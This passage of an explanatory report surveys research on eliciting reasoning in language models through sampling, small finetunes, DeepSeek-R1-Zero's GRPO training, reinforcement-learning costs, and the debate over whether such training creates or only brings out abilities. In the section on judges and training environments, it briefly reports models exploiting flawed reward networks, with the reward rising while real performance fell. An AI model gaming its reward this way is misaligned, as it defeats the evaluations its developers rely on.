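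Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, dispute the explanation for these gains. They found that such samplers do not approach the intended distribution with a realistic amount of computation. At high values of α, Karan and Du's procedure mostly keeps whichever text is more probable. Talwar and colleagues tried doing this directly with a program that wrote 16 answers in parallel and, every 64 tokens, kept the four most probable and copied them. With the base model Qwen2.5-7B, this scored 70.0% on MATH500, compared with 70.6% for a newer power sampler and 39.0% for ordinary sampling.

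They also finetuned models to match the intended distribution much more closely. One model improved, but Qwen2.5-7B began giving very short answers, because a short text usually has a higher probability than a long one. So the gains probably don't come from the exact weighting of whole answers. The experiments still support Karan and Du's broader claim, since a base model's own probabilities were enough to pick out much better answers than it usually gives.

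This works only where the model already tends to favour correct answers. On GPQA, the newer power sampler raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 28.6% to 31.9%, while random guessing among the four options gives 25%.

Finetuning can also make such selection permanent. In *Sharpen Without Search* (2026), sampling with sixteen candidates raised a model's score by 12.4 points before finetuning. After finetuning towards the sharpened distribution, the model gained 11.6 points with a single answer. Using the sampler on the finetuned model added only 1.6 points more, which suggests that finetuning had taught the model to do most of what the sampler did.

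### Finetuning on a small dataset

InstructGPT was an early sign of how much a relatively small finetune could change a language model. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) finetuned GPT-3 using about 13,000 prompts for demonstrations, 33,000 for comparing responses and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Finetuning the largest model took less than 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3. People preferred its responses to GPT-3's about 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt, so prompting recovered some of the difference. In its announcement, OpenAI suggested that finetuning had mostly unlocked abilities GPT-3 already had, because so little additional compute could not have taught it much.

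In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) generalized this idea into what they called the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that finetuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. To test it, they finetuned Meta's 65-billion-weight LLaMA base model on 1,000 carefully chosen pairs of prompts and responses, without reinforcement learning. The examples contained about 750,000 tokens, so the model's 15 passes through them came to less than 0.001% of the number of tokens it processed in pretraining.

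On 300 test prompts, human judges rated LIMA's response as equal to or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time. LIMA could also hold a conversation, although none of its 1,000 examples was a dialogue. When Zhou and colleagues added 30 example dialogues, the share of excellent replies in conversations rose from 45% to 76%. Thirty dialogues probably could not teach a model to converse from scratch. But style strongly affects which response people prefer, so these tests were favourable to a hypothesis about style. Mathematics is a tougher test, because a wrong answer scores zero however well it is presented.

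In January 2025, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues applied the same approach to mathematics in *s1*. They selected 1,000 problems from a pool of 59,000 and collected long solutions from one of Google's Gemini reasoning models. Finetuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these solutions took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors, or about seven processor-hours, which would cost tens of dollars to rent. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult competition for American high-school students, rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. It reached 56.7% when a program added the word "Wait" to stop the model from finishing too early, which often led it to recheck its work. The competition has only 30 problems, so this last increase is two more correct answers.

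The choice of examples mattered more than their number. Training on 1,000 problems chosen at random from the pool gave 36.7%. Training on all 59,000 gave 53.3%, but took nearly 400 processor-hours.

Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) obtained a similar result in *LIMO* with 817 examples and the same starting model. Finetuning raised the model's score from 16.5% to 57.1% on AIME and from 79.4% to 94.8% on MATH500. (The starting AIME score differs from the one in *s1* partly because a test of 30 problems is noisy.) They also finetuned an older Qwen model of the same size on the same examples, and it reached only about 10% on AIME. Most of the difference must have come from what the newer model had learned beforehand.

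Neither experiment shows that 1,000 examples can turn a base model into a reasoning model, because both relied on much more training beforehand. Alibaba had already finetuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on more than a million examples and then used reinforcement learning. The new solutions came largely from other companies' reasoning models, whose training had taken far more than a few processor-hours.

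### Finetuning 13 numbers

An even smaller finetune changes almost none of the model. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has about 7.6 billion weights, by adjusting only 13 numbers. Their method breaks each of the model's weight matrices W into its main directions, U, Σ and V, and keeps these fixed. It then computes a new matrix

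W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)V^T,

where each P is a fixed random matrix and the v's are the only numbers that training can change. Different layers can share the same v's, so a handful of numbers alters the whole model slightly. Stored at 16 bits each, 13 numbers occupy 26 bytes, about as much as the sentence "Let's think step by step."

With reinforcement learning, training the 13 numbers raised the score on GSM8K from 76% to 91%, and training 120 numbers raised it to 95%. Training the model to imitate written solutions raised the score only to 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues suggest that imitation wastes capacity, because a written solution contains many details of wording that don't affect whether the answer is right, and the training doesn't separate these from the details that matter. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information per attempt,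 but all of that information is about whether the answer was right.

The size of the improvement on GSM8K is uncertain, because elsewhere in the same paper the model scores 88.2% before finetuning, a figure that Morris and colleagues took from earlier work. From that baseline, training 13 numbers added less than four points. The results on harder problems are more convincing. Training 13 numbers raised the average score across six mathematics tests from 40.3% to 50.1%, and training 196 raised it to 53.2%. Finetuning all 7.6 billion weights raised it to 55.2%.

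Finding a small update can take a lot of computing. The 26-byte update for GSM8K put very little information into the model, but to find it, the model made four attempts at each of 7,500 problems and went through the set three times, for a total of 90,000 attempts. Finding the best setting for each size of update took further runs.

### Whether a small change proves the ability was there

If a tiny change is enough, that suggests the model already had the ability. For prompts and sampling, this is close to true by definition, because the weights stay the same and the correct answers come from the original model. The evidence from the 13-number experiment is almost as strong. A course in mathematics can't fit into 26 bytes, so the knowledge must already have been in the model. Morris and colleagues offer the same explanation as *LIMA*, that only the style had to change. For example, the model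 may have learned to write longer answers, which is known to help with mathematics.

The inference is weaker for a finetune on 1,000 examples. Each example in *s1* contained a long solution, so together they could have taught the model methods it had rarely or never used. A small change can also combine skills a model already has into a new ability. Suppose a model can multiply single digits, carry and add, but always stops after the first line of a long multiplication. A slight change that makes it continue would enable it to do long multiplication. The size of the change doesn't determine whether this counts as elicitation. Researchers who have compared models by pass@k disagree about what reinforcement learning adds.

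Some of the gains may also reflect what particular models saw in pretraining. Morris and colleagues found that Meta's Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen to reach the same score, and barely improved with fewer than five. They note that Qwen may have seen similar problems before. If so, part of its apparent reasoning is recall, which would still count as elicitation but would be less useful on unfamiliar problems.

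Nearly all these tests pose a self-contained question that the model can answer in one reply. Most are in mathematics, and Morris and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to science or creative writing. The others cover short programs, multiple-choice questions and chat responses. None requires a model to work for hours, recover from a failed action or remember what it learned a week earlier. There is less reason to expect a small change to bring out these abilities, because pretraining text seldom shows anyone recovering from a mistake in a long task. Choosing among several candidates may also help less on long tasks. METR's most elaborate agent did this at every step and had no clear advantage over a basic scaffold.

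## Reinforcement learning on a base model in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*s1* and *LIMO* both relied on earlier post-training and on other models' solutions. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which describes training a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, by reinforcement learning alone, without worked solutions. The company called the resulting model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *Nature* later published a peer-reviewed version of the paper.

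The training questions covered mathematics, programming, science and logic, and a program could check every answer. The model earned a reward if its mathematics answer matched the reference answer or its code passed a set of tests. It earned a second reward, of equal weight, for following the format set by the prompt, with the reasoning first and the answer second, each between its own pair of markers. Neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning. Guo and colleagues left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check. They also avoided scoring reasoning problems with a neural network, the method OpenAI had used for InstructGPT's responses, because a model under heavy training can learn to exploit such a network's mistakes.

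### Group relative policy optimisation

The training algorithm is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO (in reinforcement learning, a "policy" is how a system chooses its actions). To learn from a reward, an algorithm must compare it with the reward that was expected. An older method, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second network to predict the reward, and that network is usually about as large as the model itself. GRPO doesn't need the second network because it compares the rewards for several answers to the same question.

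For each question, the model writes a group of answers and the checker gives answer i a reward rᵢ. The algorithm then calculates the answer's advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose the model writes eight answers to a question and two are right. If we ignore the format reward, each right answer gets 1 and each wrong one gets 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If seven of the eight were right, each right answer would have an advantage of only +0.38 and the wrong one −2.65. A right answer therefore gets a larger advantage on a question that the model usually gets wrong.

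Next, the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to increase

average of min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − β × KL.

Here ρᵢ is the current probability of answer i divided by its probability when the model generated it. Increasing the first term makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Every step in an answer gets the same advantage, so the algorithm does not identify which step made the answer right. But over many attempts, steps that appear more often in right answers than in wrong ones become more common.

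The other parts of the formula limit how much the model changes. DeepSeek had the model write 8,192 answers at a time and updated the weights 16 times before collecting new ones, so the later updates used answers from a slightly older version of the model. The clip function limits how much a single answer can contribute. In the first stage of training R1, R1-Zero's successor, DeepSeek set ε to 10, so a right answer had no further effect once it had become 11 times as likely. KL measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, and β sets the penalty for moving. For R1-Zero, β was only 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the model could still change a great deal.

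If all the answers in a group are wrong, their rewards equal the mean, and the model learns nothing from the question. DeepSeek used groups of 16. If the base model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts, about 28% of groups will contain a right answer, compared with only 0.0016% if it succeeds once in a million attempts. So this training can improve the base model only if it already solves some of the questions occasionally.

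Each training step used 32 questions, and the model wrote 16 answers to each. Over 10,400 steps, it wrote about 5.3 million answers. The 13-number finetune on GSM8K needed 90,000 answers.

### Results and faults

R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Majority voting raised it to 86.7%. *s1* and *LIMO* reached about 57% on the same exam with a much smaller model. On the hardest level of a broader set of competition problems, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

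Some of the AIME problems may have been in the pretraining data. DeepSeek removed texts that shared a run of ten words or symbols with a test question, but Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this cannot catch paraphrases. A better check is the 2024 Chinese National High School Mathematics Olympiad, which took place after the base model's data ended. R1-Zero scored 88.1% on it, while DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek's ordinary chat model from the same base, scored 43.2%. Memorised problems are therefore unlikely to explain most of the improvement.

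The model's reasoning also became steadily longer, sometimes reaching thousands of tokens, although the reward did not favour length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. In one solution, the model stopped partway through an equation with nested square roots, called this an "aha moment" and began to re-evaluate its steps. Guo and colleagues argue that the model developed such behaviour by itself, because they rewarded only the result.

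Two facts make that interpretation less certain. DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200. Accuracy and answer length both jumped at that point, and "wait" became much more frequent at about the same time, so the higher limit may have caused part of the change. The base model had also seen many examples of reasoning in pretraining, including web pages with answers from OpenAI's models, so reinforcement learning may have made a familiar style of reasoning more common instead of producing a new one.

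R1-Zero was also much less useful than its mathematics scores suggest. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. On IF-Eval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, it scored 46.6%, down from the base model's 58.6%. On Aider-Polyglot, a code-editing test, it scored 12.2%, compared with 49.6% for DeepSeek-V3.

### The fuller R1 recipe

To make a usable product, DeepSeek trained a second model, R1, in four stages. The table shows R1-Zero's scores, then R1's after each stage.

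| Stage | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 (chat preference) | Aider-Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 46.6% | 24.7% | 12.2% |
| 1. Finetuning on a few thousand readable solutions | 59.0% | 71.7% | 50.1% | 6.7% |
| 2. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems | 74.0% | 72.0% | 55.8% | 25.6% |
| 3. Finetuning on about 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 78.1% | 62.1% | 44.8% |
| 4. Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general requests | 79.8% | 83.3% | 87.6% | 53.3% |

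For the first stage, DeepSeek kept correct and readable solutions from R1-Zero, and people rewrote some of them in a more conversational style. A language model then rewrote many more in the same way, and people checked the results. The second stage added a small reward for staying in one language. In the third stage, about 600,000 of the examples were correct reasoning solutions that DeepSeek had sampled from the partly trained model. The other 200,000 covered tasks such as writing and translation. In the last stage, DeepSeek used rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness from networks it had trained on 66,000 pairs of responses and 106,000 safety labels.

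All this work raised the AIME score only two points above R1-Zero's. It mainly improved instruction following, conversation and code editing. So reinforcement learning alone was enough for hard mathematics, but making the model broadly useful took many more examples and more human labour.

Even then, R1 could not use tools such as a search engine or a calculator. It fixed 49.2% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, compared with DeepSeek-V3's 42.0%. Few-shot prompting, which had helped GPT-3 so much, consistently made R1 perform worse.

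### Cost compared with pretraining

R1-Zero's training took 101,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s, which Guo and colleagues price at $202,000, assuming a rental cost of $2 an hour. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says pretraining the base model took 2,664,000 H800 GPU-hours, or about $5.3 million at the same rate. The reinforcement learning cost about 3.8% as much as pretraining. R1 needed another 46,000 GPU-hours, including the creation of its finetuning data, which brought the total for both models to $294,000, or 5.5% of the pretraining cost. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* notes that this total is in addition to the roughly $6 million spent on the base model.

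A share of 3.8% is small, though higher than the 1% typical of finetuning in Davidson and colleagues' survey. Training R1-Zero required tens of thousands of questions with checkable answers, but no example solutions. The model took more compute to run after training because it wrote much longer answers.

These sums cover only processor time for particular runs, not salaries or data collection. The published total counts only H800 hours, so it omits DeepSeek's earlier tests on a smaller model, which used A100 processors. The base model's cost also excludes earlier research and trial runs. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports outside estimates for the base model that range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. Full accounting would raise the cost of both pretraining and reinforcement learning, so the ratio between them could move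 in either direction.

A later study, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), used more than 400,000 processor-hours to develop and test a training recipe, and its largest single run took 100,000. If DeepSeek had also needed a total of four times the processor-hours of R1-Zero's final run, that would have been about 15% of the processor-hours used for pretraining.

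The cost comparison also depends on the strength of the base model. R1-Zero's finetuning was so cheap partly because DeepSeek had already paid for a very good base model. DeepSeek-V3-Base has 671 billion weights and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, including a lot of mathematics and code. Guo and colleagues credit this training data for the model's ability to produce plausible solutions, which reinforcement learning could then select. A weaker model would probably have gained less from the same $202,000. When Khatri and colleagues trained two models with the same recipe, the larger one, Meta's Llama-4 Scout, surpassed the 8-billion-weight model with a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute.

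### Growth since R1-Zero

R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took about 20 times as many processor-hours as all of DeepSeek-V3's post-training, which took 5,000. MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model that another company released later in 2025, used roughly two and a half times as many as R1-Zero. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists MiniMax-M1's reinforcement learning at 512 H800 processors for three weeks, or about 258,000 hours and $530,000.

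*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports the compute used to build a family of models, some of which were trained to reason. Reinforcement learning took about 1.4 million processor-hours, or 17% of all compute, excluding some of the data generation. It used more compute than any other stage of the reasoning models' post-training, mostly to generate the models' attempts at problems. According to the study, this share will probably keep growing as models write longer answers and developers train them to use tools. Hours on different processors aren't equivalent, so the 17% is a better guide than the 1.4 million.

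Giving reinforcement learning a larger share may also be a better use of the budget. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimated the best split of a fixed budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million weights to 28% for one with 680 million. But the largest of these models is about a thousand times smaller than DeepSeek-V3-Base, so the trend may not continue at the scale of commercial models.

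Public evidence on reinforcement learning compute in the leading closed models consists mostly of ratios. Khatri and colleagues cite OpenAI for an increase of more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3, and xAI for a similar jump between Grok-3 and Grok-4. Without the starting amount, readers can't use such a ratio to judge whether the finetuning was modest. If o1's reinforcement learning took 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase would bring it to 10% of the same pretraining run. If it took 10%, the increase would make the two equal. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* calls post-training costs under-reported and urges developers to publish them stage by stage. Until they do, outsiders can't tell whether the finetuning of a frontier model is still a small addition to its pretraining.

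### Returns to more training

Khatri and colleagues found that the benefits of additional reinforcement learning follow an S-shaped curve. For a fixed model and set of training problems, they describe the pass rate R after compute C as

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B),

where R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute that achieves half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 20%, its ceiling is 60%, C_mid is 10,000 processor-hours and B is 2, close to one of the values they measured. The pass rate would be 40% after 10,000 hours, 52% after 20,000, 57.6% after 40,000 and 59.4% after 80,000. The last doubling would cost 40,000 hours and add less than two points.

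To test the formula, they fitted it to the first 50,000 hours of a run on mathematics problems, and it closely predicted the pass rate over the next 50,000. The model had 8 billion weights, and its estimated maximum pass rate on unseen problems of the same kind was 61%.

The ceiling depends on how the training works, so when a run reaches it, reinforcement learning with a different setup may still do better. In one comparison, calculating the model's final layer with greater numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. Longer answers, larger batches and a larger model also raised it. But some methods that looked better in short runs had lower ceilings, so developers have to use a lot of compute to find out which ones work.

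*DeepSearch* (2025) also reports diminishing returns. Training a model with 1.5 billion weights for more steps used more compute but brought only marginal gains. The paper proposes using tree search to find better attempts during training, and the case for this method is stronger if the usual approach looks inefficient.

Diminishing returns on one subject would matter less for AGI if the training also improved everything else. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested this by training Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics. On BoxNet, a planning task, Qwen's success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, but Gemma's fell. The two models also moved in opposite directions on many other tests outside mathematics, despite sharing the same training data. Adding 5,000 programming problems improved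 Qwen's programming but not all its other abilities. Cheng and colleagues also found that early results predicted later ones better for some training data and test subjects than for others. A developer can't assume that training on mathematics will produce general ability, and may need to provide suitable problems in many fields.

### The cost of training environments

Each new field requires a training environment, which consists of tasks, an automatic way to score attempts and any software the model has to operate. Mathematics is one of the easiest fields, since a program only has to compare the model's answer with the correct one. Programming takes more preparation. For 7,655 competition problems whose official tests were not public, DeepSeek had a language model write programs that generated test cases. DeepSeek then discarded any tests that known correct solutions failed, and from the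 rest kept those that known wrong solutions failed.

Reinforcement learning is harder still on real software engineering tasks, because the tests take a long time to run. Guo and colleagues say this is why they did little of it on them, and R1 improved much less at these tasks than at mathematics.

A post by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, put the computing cost of one hard software task at $10 to $1,000, assuming 100 to 1,000 attempts at $0.10 to $1 each. A reader replied that this was too low by a factor of 10 or 100, since a developer would probably want about 10,000 attempts. At the same price per attempt, that would be $1,000 to $10,000 a task, or $10 million to $100 million for 10,000 tasks. Both estimates are rough guesses, and neither includes the work of building the environment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes post-training as moderately compute-intensive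 but highly labour-intensive.

When a program can't check the answer, developers can use another language model as a judge, but this takes more computing power. *Thomson* (2026), a report on training a family of language models, states that each stage of reinforcement learning needed 32 Nvidia B200 processors just to run the judges.

Judges also make mistakes that a model can learn to exploit. When DeepSeek trained a model with its helpfulness network, the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. For R1, DeepSeek therefore used such rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. Guo and colleagues expect models trained with reinforcement learning to surpass people at tasks with a reliable verifier, but they regard tasks without one, such as writing, as an open problem. More processor time alone would not solve that problem, because longer training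 gives the model more opportunity to exploit a faulty reward.

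## Whether reinforcement learning creates abilities or brings out existing ones

R1-Zero's improvement in mathematics could mean that reinforcement learning taught the model new methods, or only that it made the model use familiar ones more reliably. If this kind of training only brings out abilities the model gained in pretraining, its benefits will eventually run out, however many training environments developers build.

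### Base models given many attempts

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, April 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. A model that gained new abilities from training should still solve more problems than its base model when both get hundreds of attempts.

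For mathematics, Yue and colleagues compared base versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 7 to 32 billion weights, with versions that other researchers had already trained with reinforcement learning. Each model wrote 128 or 1,024 answers per problem, depending on the test. With one attempt, the trained models did much better. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them, even without worked examples in their prompts, which usually help base models. On one test of scientific and mathematical questions, the largest base model led by about nine points at 128 attempts. Results were similar on programming tests and problems with images, although the starting models there had already been through some finetuning. The paper won a runner-up award for best paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

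In one of their own runs, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and also tested it on 821 new ones.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

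In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain how both trends can occur at once. Training pushes a model's success rate towards 100% on some problems and towards zero on others. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 10% of its attempts and another in 2%. Its average pass@1 is 6%, and its pass@256 is almost 100%. If training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero, pass@1 rises to 45% while pass@256 falls to 50%.

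Other evidence from Yue and colleagues suggests elicitation. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained version solved 19, all of them among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and its starting model had solved all but one of those. For two AIME problems, the base model gave the trained model's solutions about the same probability per token as its own more typical answers, so it could easily have written them itself. Two problems are too few to show that this is always true.

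By contrast, when DeepSeek finetuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on solutions from R1, a stronger model, the resulting model beat the base model at every k that Yue and colleagues tested. R1's solutions gave the model methods from outside, whereas reinforcement learning trains a model only on its own attempts.

Reinforcement learning can create new abilities. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and learned to play Go better than any person. But a language model can write far more texts than there are moves in Go, and almost none of them solve a given problem. Pretraining makes solutions feasible to find because it keeps the model's attempts close to sensible text. Yue and colleagues suggest that pretraining also prevents the model from exploring unfamiliar methods, because most attempts that differ greatly from its usual writing are nonsense and earn no reward.

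Their results may not apply to larger training runs. The 450 steps in the table produced about 460,000 answers, less than a tenth of the 5.3 million in R1-Zero's training. Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but only three on new ones. The model was increasingly fitting its 2,000 training problems, which may explain some of its narrower range. When they had the model write 32 answers to each question during training instead of 8, pass@k at large k improved slightly, though the base model still scored higher. They left open whether much more training would reverse the result.

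### Format and uninformative rewards

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (September 2026), Du, Tang and colleagues found 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose the most probable next token, but got right after reinforcement learning. They then drew 64 answers to each problem from the base model, which solved 60% of the problems within four attempts, 91% within 16 and all 29 within 64.

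The base model could already solve many of these problems some of the time, since a single random attempt succeeded 23.5% of the time. A few-shot prompt worked almost as well as training, raising the base model's GSM8K score from 39.6% to 74.8%, compared with 76.0% after reinforcement learning. On the harder MATH-500 problems, the prompt raised the score from 36.0% to only 45.2%, while training raised it to 61.4%. The evidence for elicitation is therefore clearest on easy problems. The study did not include the 64-attempt test on the hard ones, where new abilities would be more likely to appear.

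Du and colleagues also examined a related model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using a sparse autoencoder, which is a network that breaks a model's internal activity into patterns people can interpret. The patterns that training strengthened most were active at paragraph breaks, arithmetic signs and the symbols around formulas. The model earned a reward only if it put the right answer between certain markers, so it could earn more reward just by learning to use them.

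To test whether these patterns caused the improvement, Du and colleagues added them to the untrained model's activity. This raised the share of answers that were both right and correctly marked from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the trained model's 17.5%. When they counted right answers in any format, the untrained model scored 27.5% and the trained model 30.8%, so most of the apparent improvement came from formatting. But another 2,000 training steps raised the share of right answers in any format from 30.0% to 40.8%, which suggests that a long training run can also improve reasoning.

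Du and colleagues cite experiments by Shao and colleagues in which some models became more accurate even when trained with "spurious" rewards, which give no useful information about whether an answer is right. A model cannot learn which methods work from such rewards, so the improvement has to come from tendencies it acquired in pretraining. A higher score after training is therefore weak evidence of a new ability unless the researchers also train a comparison model on spurious rewards.

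### Evidence that training extends a model's reach

Longer training may do more than the runs that Yue and colleagues studied. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) cites ProRL, an experiment in which Liu and colleagues prolonged the reinforcement learning. They argue that the trained model could solve some problems that the base model had failed even with extensive sampling. Their claim contradicts the view that training never extends what a model can do, but it is compatible with most gains coming from abilities the base model already had.

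Training with repeated feedback from an environment might also do more. Yue and colleagues suggested this because the models they tested wrote one answer and received one reward. *KARL* (2026), a report from the software company Databricks, describes training an agent that searches a collection of documents, reads the results and decides what to search for next. When its history becomes too long, the agent summarizes it and continues from the summary. Databricks trained the agent on two kinds of task: identifying something from several clues and writing reports from biomedical research. The agent also improved on four kinds of task it had not been trained on, such as calculating figures from long financial reports.

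The report argues that reinforcement learning did more than improve abilities the model already had. The model improved on tasks it wasn't trained on, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the improvement. This is weaker evidence that training created a new ability, because the original model may already have been able to search well but done so inconsistently. Searching more reliably would help it with all six kinds of task.

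Better use of old skills can also make a new kind of problem solvable. Wang and colleagues consider a problem with five steps, each of which a model gets right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, it solves the whole problem with probability

0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024.

If training raises the success rate of each step to 70%, the probability becomes

0.7⁵ ≈ 0.168.

The model has learned no new step, but it now solves the problem about once in six attempts instead of once in 400.

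In one study, researchers trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on single operations in four algebraic systems designed to be unfamiliar, then gave them problems that required two to five operations. They report that the trained models could solve combinations that the models could not solve before. The product of the success rates on individual steps correlated with success on whole problems, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. Some individual skills got worse, because training maximises the average reward, which can rise when gains on common problems outweigh losses on others.

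### Learning to combine known skills

Wang and colleagues' explanation assumes that a model that knows every step will sometimes combine the steps correctly. Yuan and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine them. According to *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026), Yuan and colleagues first trained models on separate functions, such as f and g, without showing them f(g(x)). Reinforcement learning then taught the models to combine the functions, and they could apply what they had learned in new settings.

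Qu ran a similar experiment to find out when this works. One operation, F, moves the first digit of a five-digit string to the end. Another, G, adds three to the first digit, with 7, 8 and 9 becoming 0, 1 and 2. Starting from 41926, F gives 19264, and G then gives 49264. Each test problem required two to four operations, including at least one F and one G. Qu prepared several versions of three small models, then gave them all the same reinforcement learning. The table shows the share of problems each version could solve within 64 attempts, before and after that training.

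| What the model had practised | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F alone | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F alone, then 300 combinations | 3.3% → 37.6% | 2.0% → 24.2% | 9.3% → 55.1% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 50.0% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G separately, then 100 combinations | 18.0% → 48.2% | 63.3% → 99.1% | 7.3% → 32.2% |
| F and G separately, then 300 combinations | 89.3% → 100% | 98.7% → 99.8% | 53.3% → 97.1% |

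All three models could perform F and G almost perfectly after practising them separately. Two of the models still learned nothing from reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution that could earn a reward. 100 examples of F and G combined were enough for them to start learning.

Gemma improved without any such examples. Qu later found that, before training, the model had solved six out of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. That is roughly one success in 20,000 attempts, but it seems to have been enough for training to build on.

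Qu distinguishes three situations a model can be in when reinforcement learning starts. In "amplification", the model already produces complete solutions often enough for training to make them more common. When it is "composition-limited", it has the individual skills but rarely or never combines them correctly, so it may need examples that combine them or a series of easier problems. When it is "acquisition-limited", it lacks at least one necessary skill and probably needs more pretraining or worked examples first. These differences would explain why researchers who start from different models and tasks reach opposite conclusions about reinforcement learning.

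The scheme is easier to apply to digit strings than to real work, where it is unclear what the individual skills are. Testing a skill separately can also mislead. After practising F and then 300 combinations, the models almost always failed when given G by itself, even though they used it correctly in some longer problems. Qu acknowledges that the experiments do not show whether measuring individual skills predicts the benefit of training better than sampling complete solutions does.

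Abdulsalam and colleagues examined how such combinations form. They trained a small model from scratch on an invented system of rewriting rules, so they knew everything it had seen. For example, one rule lets b expand into dff and dff contract into b. They pretrained the model on random chains of single steps. In reinforcement learning, the model had to reduce a long string to a single letter, and its reward depended on reaching the right one. It could write only 256 tokens, too few to write out every step of the harder problems.

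After thousands of training steps, the model began to take shortcuts. For example, if ae contracts to c and bc contracts to a, it could rewrite bae as a in one step. None of these shortcuts had been in the pretraining data. The base model had solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts, but the trained model could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts.

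Abdulsalam and colleagues also tried finetuning the model on its own successful answers. The model improved faster at first, but the finetuning soon stopped helping. A successful answer can contain an invalid shortcut that happened to do no harm, and the finetuned model learned to copy these shortcuts. GRPO, the algorithm behind R1-Zero, compares successful and failed answers to the same question, so it discourages shortcuts that appear more often in failures.

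Pretraining also affected whether useful shortcuts emerged. They emerged when the pretraining data often contained several contractions in a row, but did not emerge reliably when the data had about as many contractions but fewer consecutive ones. So a base model may need to have seen short procedures, as well as individual facts or steps, before reinforcement learning can build longer procedures.

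The same effect occurred in Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained model. Abdulsalam and colleagues first finetuned it to simplify logic circuits by removing one gate at a time. It solved 39 of 40 circuits that fitted within its token limit, but rarely solved longer ones even with 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits at four increasing levels of difficulty, with only 16 attempts each. On seven of nine circuits, it also correctly used a simplification that it had never needed in training.

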